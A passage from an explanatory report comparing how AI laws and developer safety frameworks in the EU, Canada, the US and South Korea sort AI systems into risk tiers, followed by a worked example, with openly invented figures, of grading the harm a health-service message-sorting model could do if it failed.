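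The European Commission also had to give companies guidance by 2 February 2026 on which systems are high-risk, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out only on 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts.

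### Scores and lists in Canada, the United States and South Korea

Canada grades individual systems more finely. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that federal departments use to make or support decisions about people, such as whether somebody qualifies for a benefit. Before launch, the department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire with about a hundred questions. Most answers carry points, and the total as a percentage of the maximum gives the impact level:

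- Level I, up to 25%: little or no impact, with effects that are brief and reversible
- Level II, 26–50%: moderate impact, with effects that are likely to be short-term and reversible
- Level III, 51–75%: high impact, with effects that continue and are hard to reverse
- Level IV, 76–100%: very high impact, with effects that are permanent and irreversible

Under the directive, a system at level I or II may make a decision without direct human involvement, but at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. Higher levels also have stricter requirements for outside review, staff training and explanations to the people affected. The directive doesn't set a maximum error rate for any level.

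The descriptions of the levels read like consequence classes, but the score also rises if the algorithm is a trade secret or hard to explain. These facts may make an error more likely or harder to detect, but they don't make a wrongly refused benefit any worse for the applicant.

Safeguards can also lower the level. If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for them, the questionnaire takes 15% off its impact score. A system that scored 54% would drop to about 46%, which moves it from level III to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. In Canada, good safeguards of one kind can therefore remove the requirement for another. Dam regulators avoid this by leaving a dam's condition out of its hazard class. But the deduction is small, so it only changes the level of systems just above a boundary.

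In the United States, a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, has set rules for federal agencies' use of AI since April 2025. It has a single stricter tier, "high-impact", for AI uses whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that certain listed uses are high-impact, including the safety-critical functions of dams and power grids, but they can overturn the presumption for a particular use.

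Agencies had until April 2026 to apply minimum practices to these uses. They must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and a way to stop it safely, offer an appeal to people it affects, and ask users for feedback. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum sets minimum precautions, including testing, but no minimum test result.

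South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, takes an approach closer to the EU's. An AI system is "high-impact" if it is used in a listed area, such as drinking water, energy, health care, hiring or lending, and could significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. A company unsure whether its system qualifies can ask the science ministry to decide. Operators of high-impact systems must manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, provide human supervision and keep records. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

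### Sorting models by training compute

General-purpose models have no single use by which to classify them, so the EU added another tier for them, based mainly on how much arithmetic a developer performs to train the model. If this exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk that could spread widely through the EU's economy or society. Training on 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach this total in about 29 days.

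Training compute is attractive as a measure mainly because developers know it before they finish training. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a proposal for controlling access to AI, Toh and Jain (2026) call compute a coarse measure whose link to capability weakens as training methods become more efficient. A model below the compute threshold today may be able to do what only a model above it could do two years ago.

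English reservoir law has a similar threshold. It covers reservoirs that can hold at least 25,000 cubic metres of water above the surrounding ground, because a large volume could do a lot of damage. The regulator then looks at what is downstream to decide whether each reservoir is high-risk. The compute threshold is like the volume test, but the EU has no equally definite second step.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. Its criteria include the model's abilities and reach. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This is one of the few places where AI law measures exposure, but the count doesn't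 distinguish businesses that use the model to write advertisements from those that use it to run a chemical plant.

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how to comply. It covers four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model.

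For each risk, a developer that signs the code must define its own risk tiers. They must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer also decides in advance how much risk it would accept, and adds a safety margin. So the law puts a model in the systemic-risk tier by counting operations, and the company defines the finer tiers within it.

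### Capability thresholds in developers' own frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had their own policies defining capability thresholds at which they call for stronger security or release controls. The usual test is whether the model could significantly help someone carry out a very harmful act, or could do something dangerous on its own.

OpenAI states the severity of the harm most clearly. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each area, High and Critical. A model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training to create a known threat. It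 has Critical capability if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before the release of a High model and during the development of a Critical one.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, they cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The company takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. It recommends a security level for each threshold to prevent theft of the model.

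Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or release a model past a threshold without the matching safeguards. The new version still has thresholds, such as one for help with biological weapons, but separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also relies more on regular public risk reports. A competitor's behaviour can therefore affect the safeguards, whereas a weak flood wall in one English town would hardly be accepted as a reason to build a weaker one in the next.

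These thresholds are partly based on consequences, since the companies chose abilities that could lead to mass deaths. But an ability to help with a weapon only does harm if somebody tries to build one, gets past the safeguards and succeeds at every other step, so capability may not be a good guide to harm. The frameworks contain few numerical requirements for the safeguards, and company staff, sometimes with outside advice, judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

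Toh and Jain compare three ways to assign models to tiers. Self-assignment under a published framework is quick but not independently verified. Legal thresholds have more authority but are coarse and slow to change. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that would certify tiers using published tests, a role national AI safety institutes might fill. The Dutch experience with flood standards suggests that outside review can matter a great deal, since another institute found the error behind the Betuwe standard.

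### Deaths and dollars in American state law

Three American states specify the harm in their laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, including the capability thresholds they use.

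A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also evade its developer's or user's control, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

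OpenAI's threshold is far higher than California's, at harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But each is a single threshold, whereas the Dutch limit for chemical plants sets a lower acceptable probability as the death toll rises. California's law classes an incident that kills 51 people and one that kills 51,000 as equally catastrophic, and it sets no acceptable probability for either.

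California's definition also requires the harm to come from a "single incident". Suppose a widely used model gave the same wrong medical advice to a million people and 1,000 of them died, each at home and on a different day. This would be a common-mode failure, but it would probably not meet the definition, because the deaths would be separate incidents and bad advice is not one of the listed forms. The definition covers attacks and loss of control better than ordinary errors repeated many times.

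Training compute and revenue determine who has the duties, not the definition. A company with revenue of $490 million does not have to publish a framework, even if its model is as capable as one from a company with $510 million. Legislators probably had good reasons for this, since small firms can't easily afford a compliance department, but those reasons concern the cost of regulation, not the severity of the harm.

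New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that passed in 2025 set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and later amendments brought it close to California's definition. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 starts on the same day and places similar duties on large frontier developers. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of them, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits will be useful for checking whether a company has followed its framework, but the company will have chosen the standard it is checked against.

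### The regimes side by side

| Regime | What it sorts | What decides the tier | Main requirements in the stricter tiers | Required performance | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systems | Uses | Legislators' lists, product law and the provider's stated purpose | A ban, or risk management, documents and human oversight | "Appropriate" accuracy, which the provider declares | Bans apply; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
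| Canada's directive | Federal decision systems | Questionnaire score | Outside review; a person decides at levels III and IV | No figure | In force |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies' uses | Effect on rights or safety | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, appeals | No figure | In force |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Mainly uses | Listed area and significant effect | Risk management, explanations, human supervision | No figure | In force, with a grace period for fines |
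| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models | 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Developers who sign the code set their own limits | In force |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks | Models | Capability tests | Stronger security and safeguards | The company's judgement, mostly without figures | Company policy; California requires large developers to publish one |
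| California, New York and Illinois | Developers | Mainly training compute and revenue | Published framework, incident reports; audits in Illinois | No figure | California in force; the others start in January 2027 |

### Whether the EU's tiers are based on risk

Officials describe the EU's tiers as based on risk. *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that the higher the risk, the stricter the regulation. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, much as flood managers do, so one might expect someone to have estimated both for each category.

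Gasiola and colleagues found that nobody had published a method for sorting AI systems into risk levels. EU legislators and the Commission set the levels by considering types of use in the abstract, not by measuring particular systems. Neither the Commission's 2021 impact assessment nor its later guidelines set out a way to calculate risk. In the impact assessment, the Commission said that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money.

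A calculation would have been difficult because the probability depends on what one counts as an event. Suppose a system has a 1 in a million chance of causing serious harm each time somebody uses it, and people use it 10 million times a year. The expected number of harms over the year is ten, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. A company could quote the figure for a single use and a regulator the figure for the year, and both would be correct.

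Severity has no obvious unit either. An EU court awarded €400 to a man whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully sent abroad, but there is no comparable price for damage to democracy or freedom of expression. Gasiola and colleagues think regulators could rank harms without pricing them. The Canadian levels do roughly this by ranking permanent effects above temporary ones.

Risk is usually calculated by multiplying the severity of each possible harm by its likelihood and adding up the results. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act does not fit this formula, because a very severe but very unlikely harm could get a low score and escape regulation. The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, regardless of how likely each use is to harm somebody.

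They conclude that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which a regulator first asks how bad the harm could be and considers its probability only if the severity passes a threshold. A regulator who started with probability would dismiss rare disasters before considering how severe they could be. On this reading, Annex III lists uses where the harm could be severe, and the exemption then removes systems that are unlikely to cause it.

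This interpretation is based on the finished law, not on a record of how legislators chose the categories, and the exemption fits it imperfectly. A system that only prepares a file for a human assessor may make as many mistakes as any other, but they do less damage if the assessor catches them. The exemption therefore seems to depend at least as much on the consequences of a mistake as on its probability.

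If the severity-first reading is right, the EU's tiers are closer to consequence classes than to levels of risk, as they are commonly but inaccurately described. That alone is no reason to change them, since dam hazard classes also leave out likelihood. The tiers differ from consequence classes in two ways that matter more than the inaccurate description.

The benefits of an AI use can change its tier, whereas a dam's hazard class isn't lowered because the dam supplies drinking water to a city. Employers may not use AI to read workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola and colleagues treat this exception as a balancing decision, in which a legitimate purpose justifies moving the same intrusive technology from the banned category to the high-risk one.

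The tier also mostly ignores exposure. Software that screens 50 applicants a year for a local bakery and software that screens 5 million for large employers are both high-risk and subject to the same list of requirements. Providers must take account of a system's purpose and risks when they meet those requirements, so the second system's provider should do more, but the tier doesn't specify how much more.

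When the Commission revises the list, it must consider exposure and the other criteria in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, many of which a flood manager would recognise. They include how widely people use the system, how intense the harm could be and how many people it could affect, whether a person can override the system, whether the people affected can opt out, and how easy the result is to reverse. The Commission must also consider the system's benefits and any harm it has already caused. These criteria could serve as a consequence assessment for an individual system, but the Act applies them only to whole categories of use.

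### The case for a fixed list

Because Annex III is a fixed list, a company that wants to sell software for marking exams can see that the software will probably be classed as high-risk before spending anything on development. If the tier depended on a measured probability of harm, the company might have to build the system and run it for a year to find out.

Estimating a probability also costs money. Gasiola and colleagues point out that it may require billions of usage records, extensive tests and a way to trace harms that appear long afterwards, which small companies can hardly afford. The rarest and worst events may have no records at all. The American dam classes similarly save effort.

 

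The strongest reason for using a list is that it makes it harder for companies to argue their systems into a lower tier. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks the risk assessment method that puts its system in a lower tier. For instance, a company that assigns zero probability to harms it has never observed has a reason to keep few records. A list sorts systems by purpose, such as marking exams, which doesn't change with the statistical method. The exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk weakens this advantage, because providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify.

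Some researchers would prefer a score to tiers. In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) say the EU's broad categories leave "no room for finer distinctions". They sort the failures in more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents into 29 groups, then score each weakness by likelihood and impact and adjust for factors such as where an organisation uses the system. This could help a company decide which faults to fix first, but as a legal test it would give the company many more inputs to dispute. Incident records are also a poor guide to how often systems fail, because nobody counts all the times they worked.

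The main drawback of a list is that it can miss things. Annex III covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not flood defence. An AI system that decides when to close a storm barrier could therefore fall outside the high-risk category, unless it qualified through the product route, even though a wrong decision could flood a city. The Commission could probably add flood defence, because critical infrastructure is already a listed area. Legislators would have to amend the Act to add a use outside all eight areas.

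### The closest match to a minimum condition grade

Canada's directive comes closest to setting standards by the consequences of failure. It grades each system separately by how serious and lasting its effects would be, and the requirements become stricter as the level rises. The EU's high-risk category covers far more of the economy but groups very different systems together, and the American state laws sort companies rather than systems.

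Canada's directive has no second scale like England's condition grades. A Canadian department knows that its system is at level III, but it has no grade for how well the system works and no minimum grade for level III. The directive is more like the aviation standard for software, but without aviation's target failure rate for the whole system.

The EU's new ban on sexual images comes closer to setting a minimum condition. It can apply to a general image generator even if the provider never intended it to make such images. If users could foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without major technical changes, the provider may not sell the system unless it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent this. Two generators with the same abilities can therefore have different legal status if only one has adequate safeguards.

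The limit remains vague. Under the amending regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce the chance of producing them. The minimum will therefore rise as other companies improve their safeguards, whether or not the harm has changed. If a regulator's testers got a banned image in one of 10,000 attempts, the law would give them no figure to compare that rate with.

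## Grading the consequences of failure for one AI deployment

Most of these rules sort systems by purpose or by training compute, so they don't measure how much harm a particular system would do if it failed. An assessor can work this out for a single deployment in six steps: state the system's function, list the ways it can fail, trace each failure to harm, count the people it could affect, rate the severity, and adjust for backup, warning time and reversibility.

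Suppose a health service uses one language model for two jobs. The model sorts patients' messages by urgency, so that nurses read the urgent ones first, and it drafts notes of staff meetings. All the figures for this health service are invented.

### From the function to the harm

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a method for deciding whether an AI system may operate, argues for assessing the whole deployment rather than the model alone, because the model's instructions, tools, permissions and data change what a failure can do. For example, a model that can send replies to patients can do harm that one limited to sorting their messages cannot. The drawback is that someone has to assess each deployment separately and revisit the assessment when a part changes.

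The statement should be specific enough to check. "Help nurses manage their messages" is too vague, but "put every message that needs a reply within an hour at the top of the queue within five minutes" is specific enough. The statement should also cover uses that the health service can foresee. For example, staff might use the note-drafting tool in meetings about individual patients, where a wrong dose in the notes could hurt somebody.

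Engineers often list failures by asking what would happen if the system did nothing, did the wrong thing, acted too late or acted when it shouldn't. The message sorter could stop working, mark an urgent message as routine, mark it correctly but two hours late, or mark a routine message as urgent. Enough of these false alarms would make it hard to find the messages that are actually urgent.

Nuclear and aerospace engineers often go further and calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works poorly for a neural network, which doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates. In the paper's method, assessors search for hazards by going through the system's capabilities, knowledge and what it can access, and they estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands,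 such as factors of ten. This search takes longer than asking four questions about a function. It is probably worth the time for a system that acts through many tools, but excessive for one that only sorts messages.

An assessor can trace the path to harm forwards or backwards, and Wisakanto and colleagues recommend both. Going forwards, the assessor starts with the model marking a message about chest pain as routine, and sees that a nurse might not read it until the next morning, after the patient has had a heart attack. Going backwards, the assessor imagines a patient who died after writing in and asks how that could have happened.

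Working backwards also reveals harm that involves no failure. If the health service told the model to treat all repeat prescriptions as routine, a patient who had run out of insulin might wait three days even though the model followed its instructions. Srivastava assesses such harm separately from harm caused by failure, and does the same for misuse, such as patients typing "chest pain" because they have learned that it gets a faster reply.

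### Counting the exposure

Srivastava distinguishes five quantities that people easily confuse. For the message sorter, they are everything the health service handles, including phone calls; the messages the model sorts; the messages it sorts wrongly; the errors that harm a patient; and the harm beyond what would have happened without the model. If the service receives 100,000 messages a year and 2,000 are urgent, the exposure to missed urgent messages is 2,000. Using 100,000 would overstate it by a factor of fifty.

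The last of the five quantities requires a comparison with the old arrangement, in which nurses read messages in order of arrival and sometimes reached urgent ones too late. This comparison matters for deciding whether to use the model at all, but it is a poor reason to lower the consequence class. A flood manager would not accept a weaker wall just because the town used to flood without one.

The assessor also has to choose a unit for counting harm. Harm per missed message suits ordinary errors, which happen one at a time. But a faulty software update could make the model miss every urgent message for a week, about 38 in all. Srivastava therefore asks for at least one severe but plausible scenario for each serious consequence, including the failure of shared components. The scenario is meant to show whether the organisation could cope, so nobody has to estimate its probability.

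### Choosing a severity scale

Several groups have proposed severity scales for AI, and the same event can fall at very different levels on different scales. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, has four levels: catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. One death or a loss of $10 million is enough to make an event catastrophic. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts these levels for AI systems that carry out work such as financial audits, keeping the names but defining the levels by the effect on the work. A catastrophic failure compromises the whole process, a critical one produces a materially wrong result or misses something significant, and a marginal one leaves the result degraded but usable.

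A person must review failures in the top two levels, while marginal failures are sampled only occasionally. In a trial on 220 runs of a simulated audit system, the method put 10,210 findings in the marginal level and 243 in the critical level, so reviewers had to examine only the 243. This saves reviewers a lot of work, but they could easily miss a serious problem that the rules mislabel as marginal.

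For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge AI risks to society on a five-level scale. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including injury, financial loss, discrimination and loss of privacy. An event that kills between 1 and 99 people is at level 3, and level 5 starts at a million deaths. This scale would be of little use to the health service, because one death and ninety deaths would get the same rating.

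A medical scale fits better. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated mistaken treatment steps using the World Health Organization's five classes of patient harm: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Severe harm requires a life-saving or other major intervention, shortens life expectancy or causes major lasting damage. The scale describes harm to one patient, so an assessor also needs the exposure count.

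| Scale | Made for | Where the death of one patient falls |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Military systems | Catastrophic, the highest of 4 levels |
| Boston and colleagues | AI systems in regulated work | No level for deaths; a missed urgent message would probably count as critical, the second highest of 4 |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI risks to society | Substantial, the middle of 5 levels |
| World Health Organization | Harm to patients | Death, the highest of 5 classes |

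A label such as "critical" therefore means little without the scale it comes from. Even within one scale, the levels may not match across different kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their top level includes both permanent authoritarian rule and a million deaths, although some people might equate such rule with a hundred million deaths. After testing the scale with six experts, they raised the financial threshold for the top level from $10 billion to $100 billion. Level 4 still ends at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion falls between the two levels.

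Another choice is whether to combine different harms into one score. Muhammad and colleagues do this in CORTEX, which is useful for deciding what to fix first. Srivastava rejects a combined score and records twelve kinds of consequence separately, classing a system as high-consequence if any one of them is severe or irreversible. A low financial loss therefore cannot offset a death. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, take a middle position, ranking harms by severity without assuming equal steps between levels, because they consider precise scores often arbitrary. Separate records seem best for setting a minimum standard, since the worst harm should determine how strict the standard is.

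The assessor must also decide whether to rate the typical outcome or the worst credible one. Most missed messages would do no lasting harm, so rating the typical outcome would put the sorter in a low class despite the occasional death. Rating the worst outcome is risky because an assessor with enough imagination can link almost any system to a catastrophe. Requiring a plausible chain of events from the earlier tracing step limits that risk.

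### Adjusting for backup, warning time and reversibility

The nurses also read the messages marked as routine, so they are a backup for the model. The value of this backup depends on how often they catch urgent messages that the model has missed. They may catch a smaller share of these than of urgent messages in general, because messages that are hard for the model to classify may also be hard for people, and because a nurse who sees the label "routine" may read less carefully.

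Srivastava says that when combining safeguards, the assessor should assume their failures coincide as much as possible unless there is evidence that they are independent. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another 20%, both would fail together 10% of the time under this assumption, compared with 2% if the failures were independent.

A safeguard also has to work in time. A nurse who finds every missed message the next morning has detected every failure, but too late for the patient with chest pain. Srivastava separates the chance of detecting a failure, the chance of acting soon enough after detecting it, and the chance that the action then contains the problem. If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, the safeguard stops only about 58% of failures.

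Reversibility should describe the harm rather than the system's output. A wrong label that a nurse can correct in a second can still lead to irreversible heart damage. Srivastava, however, sorts AI systems' actions by how easily they can be reversed, from those with no outside effect to those that are permanent, and uses this to decide which actions need human approval.

Some methods combine these adjustments in a grid that pairs the system's influence with the consequence of a wrong decision. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed this for AI used in drug development. Influence is how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence. Influence and consequence are both high if a model alone decides which trial participants can go home without monitoring, and a wrong choice could kill one of them. A model that checks how full a drug's vials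 are has less influence if a laboratory also tests every batch, even though a badly filled vial could harm a patient.

*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar grid for language models in engineering, with four levels of autonomy, from assisting a person to acting with no oversight, and three levels of impact. It compares autonomy to controllability, which in the older safety standards for industry and cars means how far a person can still prevent the harm. The grid leaves out exposure, which the older standards also consider, so a tool gets the same rating whether ten or ten thousand engineers use it.

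These grids give credit for human review, and assessors disagree about whether a consequence class should do so. The pumping station in the flood scheme could have had a looser minimum if it had a second set of pumps. But Srivastava sets the class as if the safeguards did not exist, and considers them only when estimating the remaining risk. Giving credit too early is dangerous when the risk level determines the type of oversight, as it does in *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025). In that scheme, a person takes part in the decisions of medium-risk and high-risk systems but only monitors low-risk ones. If the nurses' checks had already moved the message sorter into the low-risk group, the health service could use that rating to justify stopping the checks. It is safer to ignore the checks when setting the class and count them later, when calculating how well the model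 must perform.

### Expected harm from one missed message

The steps fit into a formula that Srivastava takes from Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*:

expected loss = probability of failure × probability of harm given failure × average severity of that harm

The Dutch formula for individual flood risk has the same structure. In both formulas, the first factor describes how well the asset or system works, and the remaining factors give the consequences of failure.

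Srivastava and Sah illustrate the middle factor with a hypothetical lender that assesses 1,000 loan applications a month. The model fails on 3% of them, and each failure that causes harm costs $50,000 on average. If 85% of failures cause harm, the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers reduce that share to 15%, the expected loss falls to $225,000, even though the model is no more accurate.

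The original formula assumes that harm happens only after a failure, and that the degree of automation does not affect how often the model fails. Srivastava and Sah recognise that the second assumption may be wrong, because a more automated system might encounter more unusual cases, or its owner might test it more carefully. Srivastava's later version avoids both assumptions by treating harm that occurs without a failure separately and estimating every factor for the deployment as a whole.

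For the message sorter, suppose that nurses catch 90% of the urgent messages the model misses, in time to help, and that 5% of the rest end in serious harm, meaning severe harm or death on the medical scale. The expected harm from one missed message is then:

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 serious harms

The expected number of serious harms per missed urgent message is 0.005, or one for every 200 misses. If the model missed all 2,000 urgent messages in a year, the expected total would be ten serious harms. The health service can use the 0.005 figure to work out what miss rate to allow.

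The result depends heavily on how many of the model's misses the nurses catch. If they caught 80% instead of 90%, the expected harm per miss would double, and without them it would be ten times as high. A single week could also be much worse than the average. If a faulty update made the model miss all 38 urgent messages in a week, and the overworked nurses caught only half of them, about one serious harm would be expected that week.

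Each factor needs its own evidence:

| Factor | Question for the message sorter | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | How often does the model mark an urgent message as routine? | Tests on messages like those the service receives; records of misses that nurses caught |
| Probability of harm given failure | How often do nurses miss it too, and how often does the delay then cause harm? | Fictional urgent messages marked as routine and placed in the nurses' queue on ordinary working days; studies of delayed treatment |
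| Severity given harm | How badly does the delay hurt the patient? | Patient records and clinicians' ratings |

Lists of past accidents cannot supply the first factor, because they leave out failures that somebody caught and rarely include how often people used the system. Srivastava and Sah recommend keeping a log of near misses for this reason. The size of a single loss doesn't show how often failures happen either. In 2012 faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah assume a maximum loss of $500 million and a 0.9 chance that a failure causes harm, and infer from the loss that this type of software release had a 98% probability of failure. But the firm would have lost the same amount that day if only one such release in a thousand went wrong.

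The factors can also affect each other. In one of Srivastava's invented examples, a limit on payments reduces the probability of harm from 0.80 to 0.01 but raises the average severity from 60 to 70, because the harms that still get through are larger. Nurses might also raise the average severity if they caught mild cases more easily than dangerous ones, or lower it if dangerous symptoms stood out. The formula is correct by definition, but Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the whole method leads to better decisions.

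### Why the meeting notes belong in a lower class

The same model also drafts notes for 3,000 staff meetings a year. If one draft in ten contains a significant error, such as the wrong date for a training day, that is 300 errors a year, which could easily be more than the number of urgent messages the model misses.

| | Sorting patient messages | Drafting meeting notes |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | An urgent message marked as routine | A wrong date or task |
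| Path to harm | Treatment comes too late | Somebody prepares for the wrong day |
| Exposure | 2,000 urgent messages a year | 3,000 meetings a year |
| Worst credible harm | Death | Wasted time |
| Backup | Nurses read the routine queue | People at the meeting read the draft |
| Warning time | Sometimes less than an hour | Usually days |
| Reversibility | Often permanent | Easy to correct |

The notes belong in a lower class because their errors, however many there are, do little harm and people can correct them. This assessment depends on the notes being about staff matters. If doctors started using the tool to record treatment decisions, an error could change a patient's medicine, and the health service would have to assess that use as a separate deployment.

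### How far trained raters agree on severity

All these classes rely on people to judge severity, and trained raters often disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses that four language models had written to fictional people with mental health problems. After practising together with the rating scales for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists rated each response from 1 to 5 on eight measures, including the severity of potential harm.

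The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on severity. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses, was 0.19. Jafari and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Averaging the psychiatrists' ratings raised it only to 0.41. By a second measure, which corrects for chance, their agreement was almost exactly what random rating would produce.

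These figures may exaggerate the disagreement. One psychiatrist's severity ratings averaged 4.73 out of 5, and when most ratings fall near one end of a scale, even small differences between raters produce a low correlation. But the interviews suggest the disagreement was real. One psychiatrist first asked whether a response could hurt someone, another whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and the third whether it suited the person's culture. More practice with the scale would probably not have removed these differences.

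The psychiatrists also barely separated severity from likelihood. Their ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.91, although the instructions defined them separately. This is a problem for consequence classes, which are supposed to exclude likelihood. If raters judge a disaster less severe because it seems unlikely, the system may end up in too low a class.

Other studies found better agreement, especially about which harms are more severe than others. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, four raters reached moderate agreement on severity, with scores of 0.43 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their typical harm ratings ranged from 2 for the most lenient rater to 4 for the strictest, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), where raters judged how harmful model outputs were, disagreements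 were mostly about whether an output was harmless or mildly harmful. Raters almost never placed the same output at opposite ends of the scale.

Agreement on how systems rank helps a manager decide which one to improve first. It helps less with a minimum standard, because someone still has to decide which class each system belongs in, and a difference of one level is enough to change the requirements.

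Raters of real incidents also often lack information. Vei and colleagues cite earlier research in which curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, often gave the same incident different severity ratings because they knew too little about it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 AI incidents involving children. In a random sample of 150, its researchers agreed acceptably on the type of harm, but only moderately on how the system had failed and whether to flag the incident as a worst case.

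The health service has an advantage over most of these raters because it knows its patients, its nurses and what usually happens after a delay. It can also define severity by facts in medical records, such as whether the patient needed emergency surgery. Several people should still rate each failure separately before they discuss it. If their ratings fall in different classes, the stricter class is safer until there is better evidence.

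### The Boeing 737 MAX

Raters can also agree on the wrong rating because they share a mistaken assumption. Boeing rated MCAS on the assumption that pilots would correct an unwanted activation, and its engineers tested this in a simulator. But according to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which reviewed the assessment in September 2019, they simulated only the unwanted movement of the tail and left out the sensor fault that could cause it.

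In both accidents, a faulty sensor reading also made the control column shake and set off speed and altitude warnings. The pilots had to work out what was happening amid these alarms while MCAS kept pushing the nose down. When Boeing analysed how harm could occur, it started with the movement of the tail instead of the sensor fault that caused it, and so missed the fault's other effects.

There was some evidence against the assumption before the accidents. A US congressional committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's assessment assumed a response within about four seconds.

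Boeing had in effect counted the pilots as a backup when it set the rating, and the lower rating allowed it to leave out a technical backup. A higher rating would have required stronger protection against a sensor fault. Indonesian investigators concluded in October 2019 that the assumptions about pilots had followed industry guidelines but were incorrect, and that they had helped make it acceptable for MCAS to rely on a single sensor.

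The assumption that nurses catch 90% of missed messages has the same weakness. If the health service measured that rate in a quiet week, with nurses who knew about the test, the result would be poor evidence of how many they would catch in a week when a faulty update hid dozens of urgent messages and filled the top of the queue with false alarms. A realistic test would include both effects of the update, and it might show that each missed message causes far more than 0.005 serious harms.

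## Setting a minimum performance level and testing whether it is met

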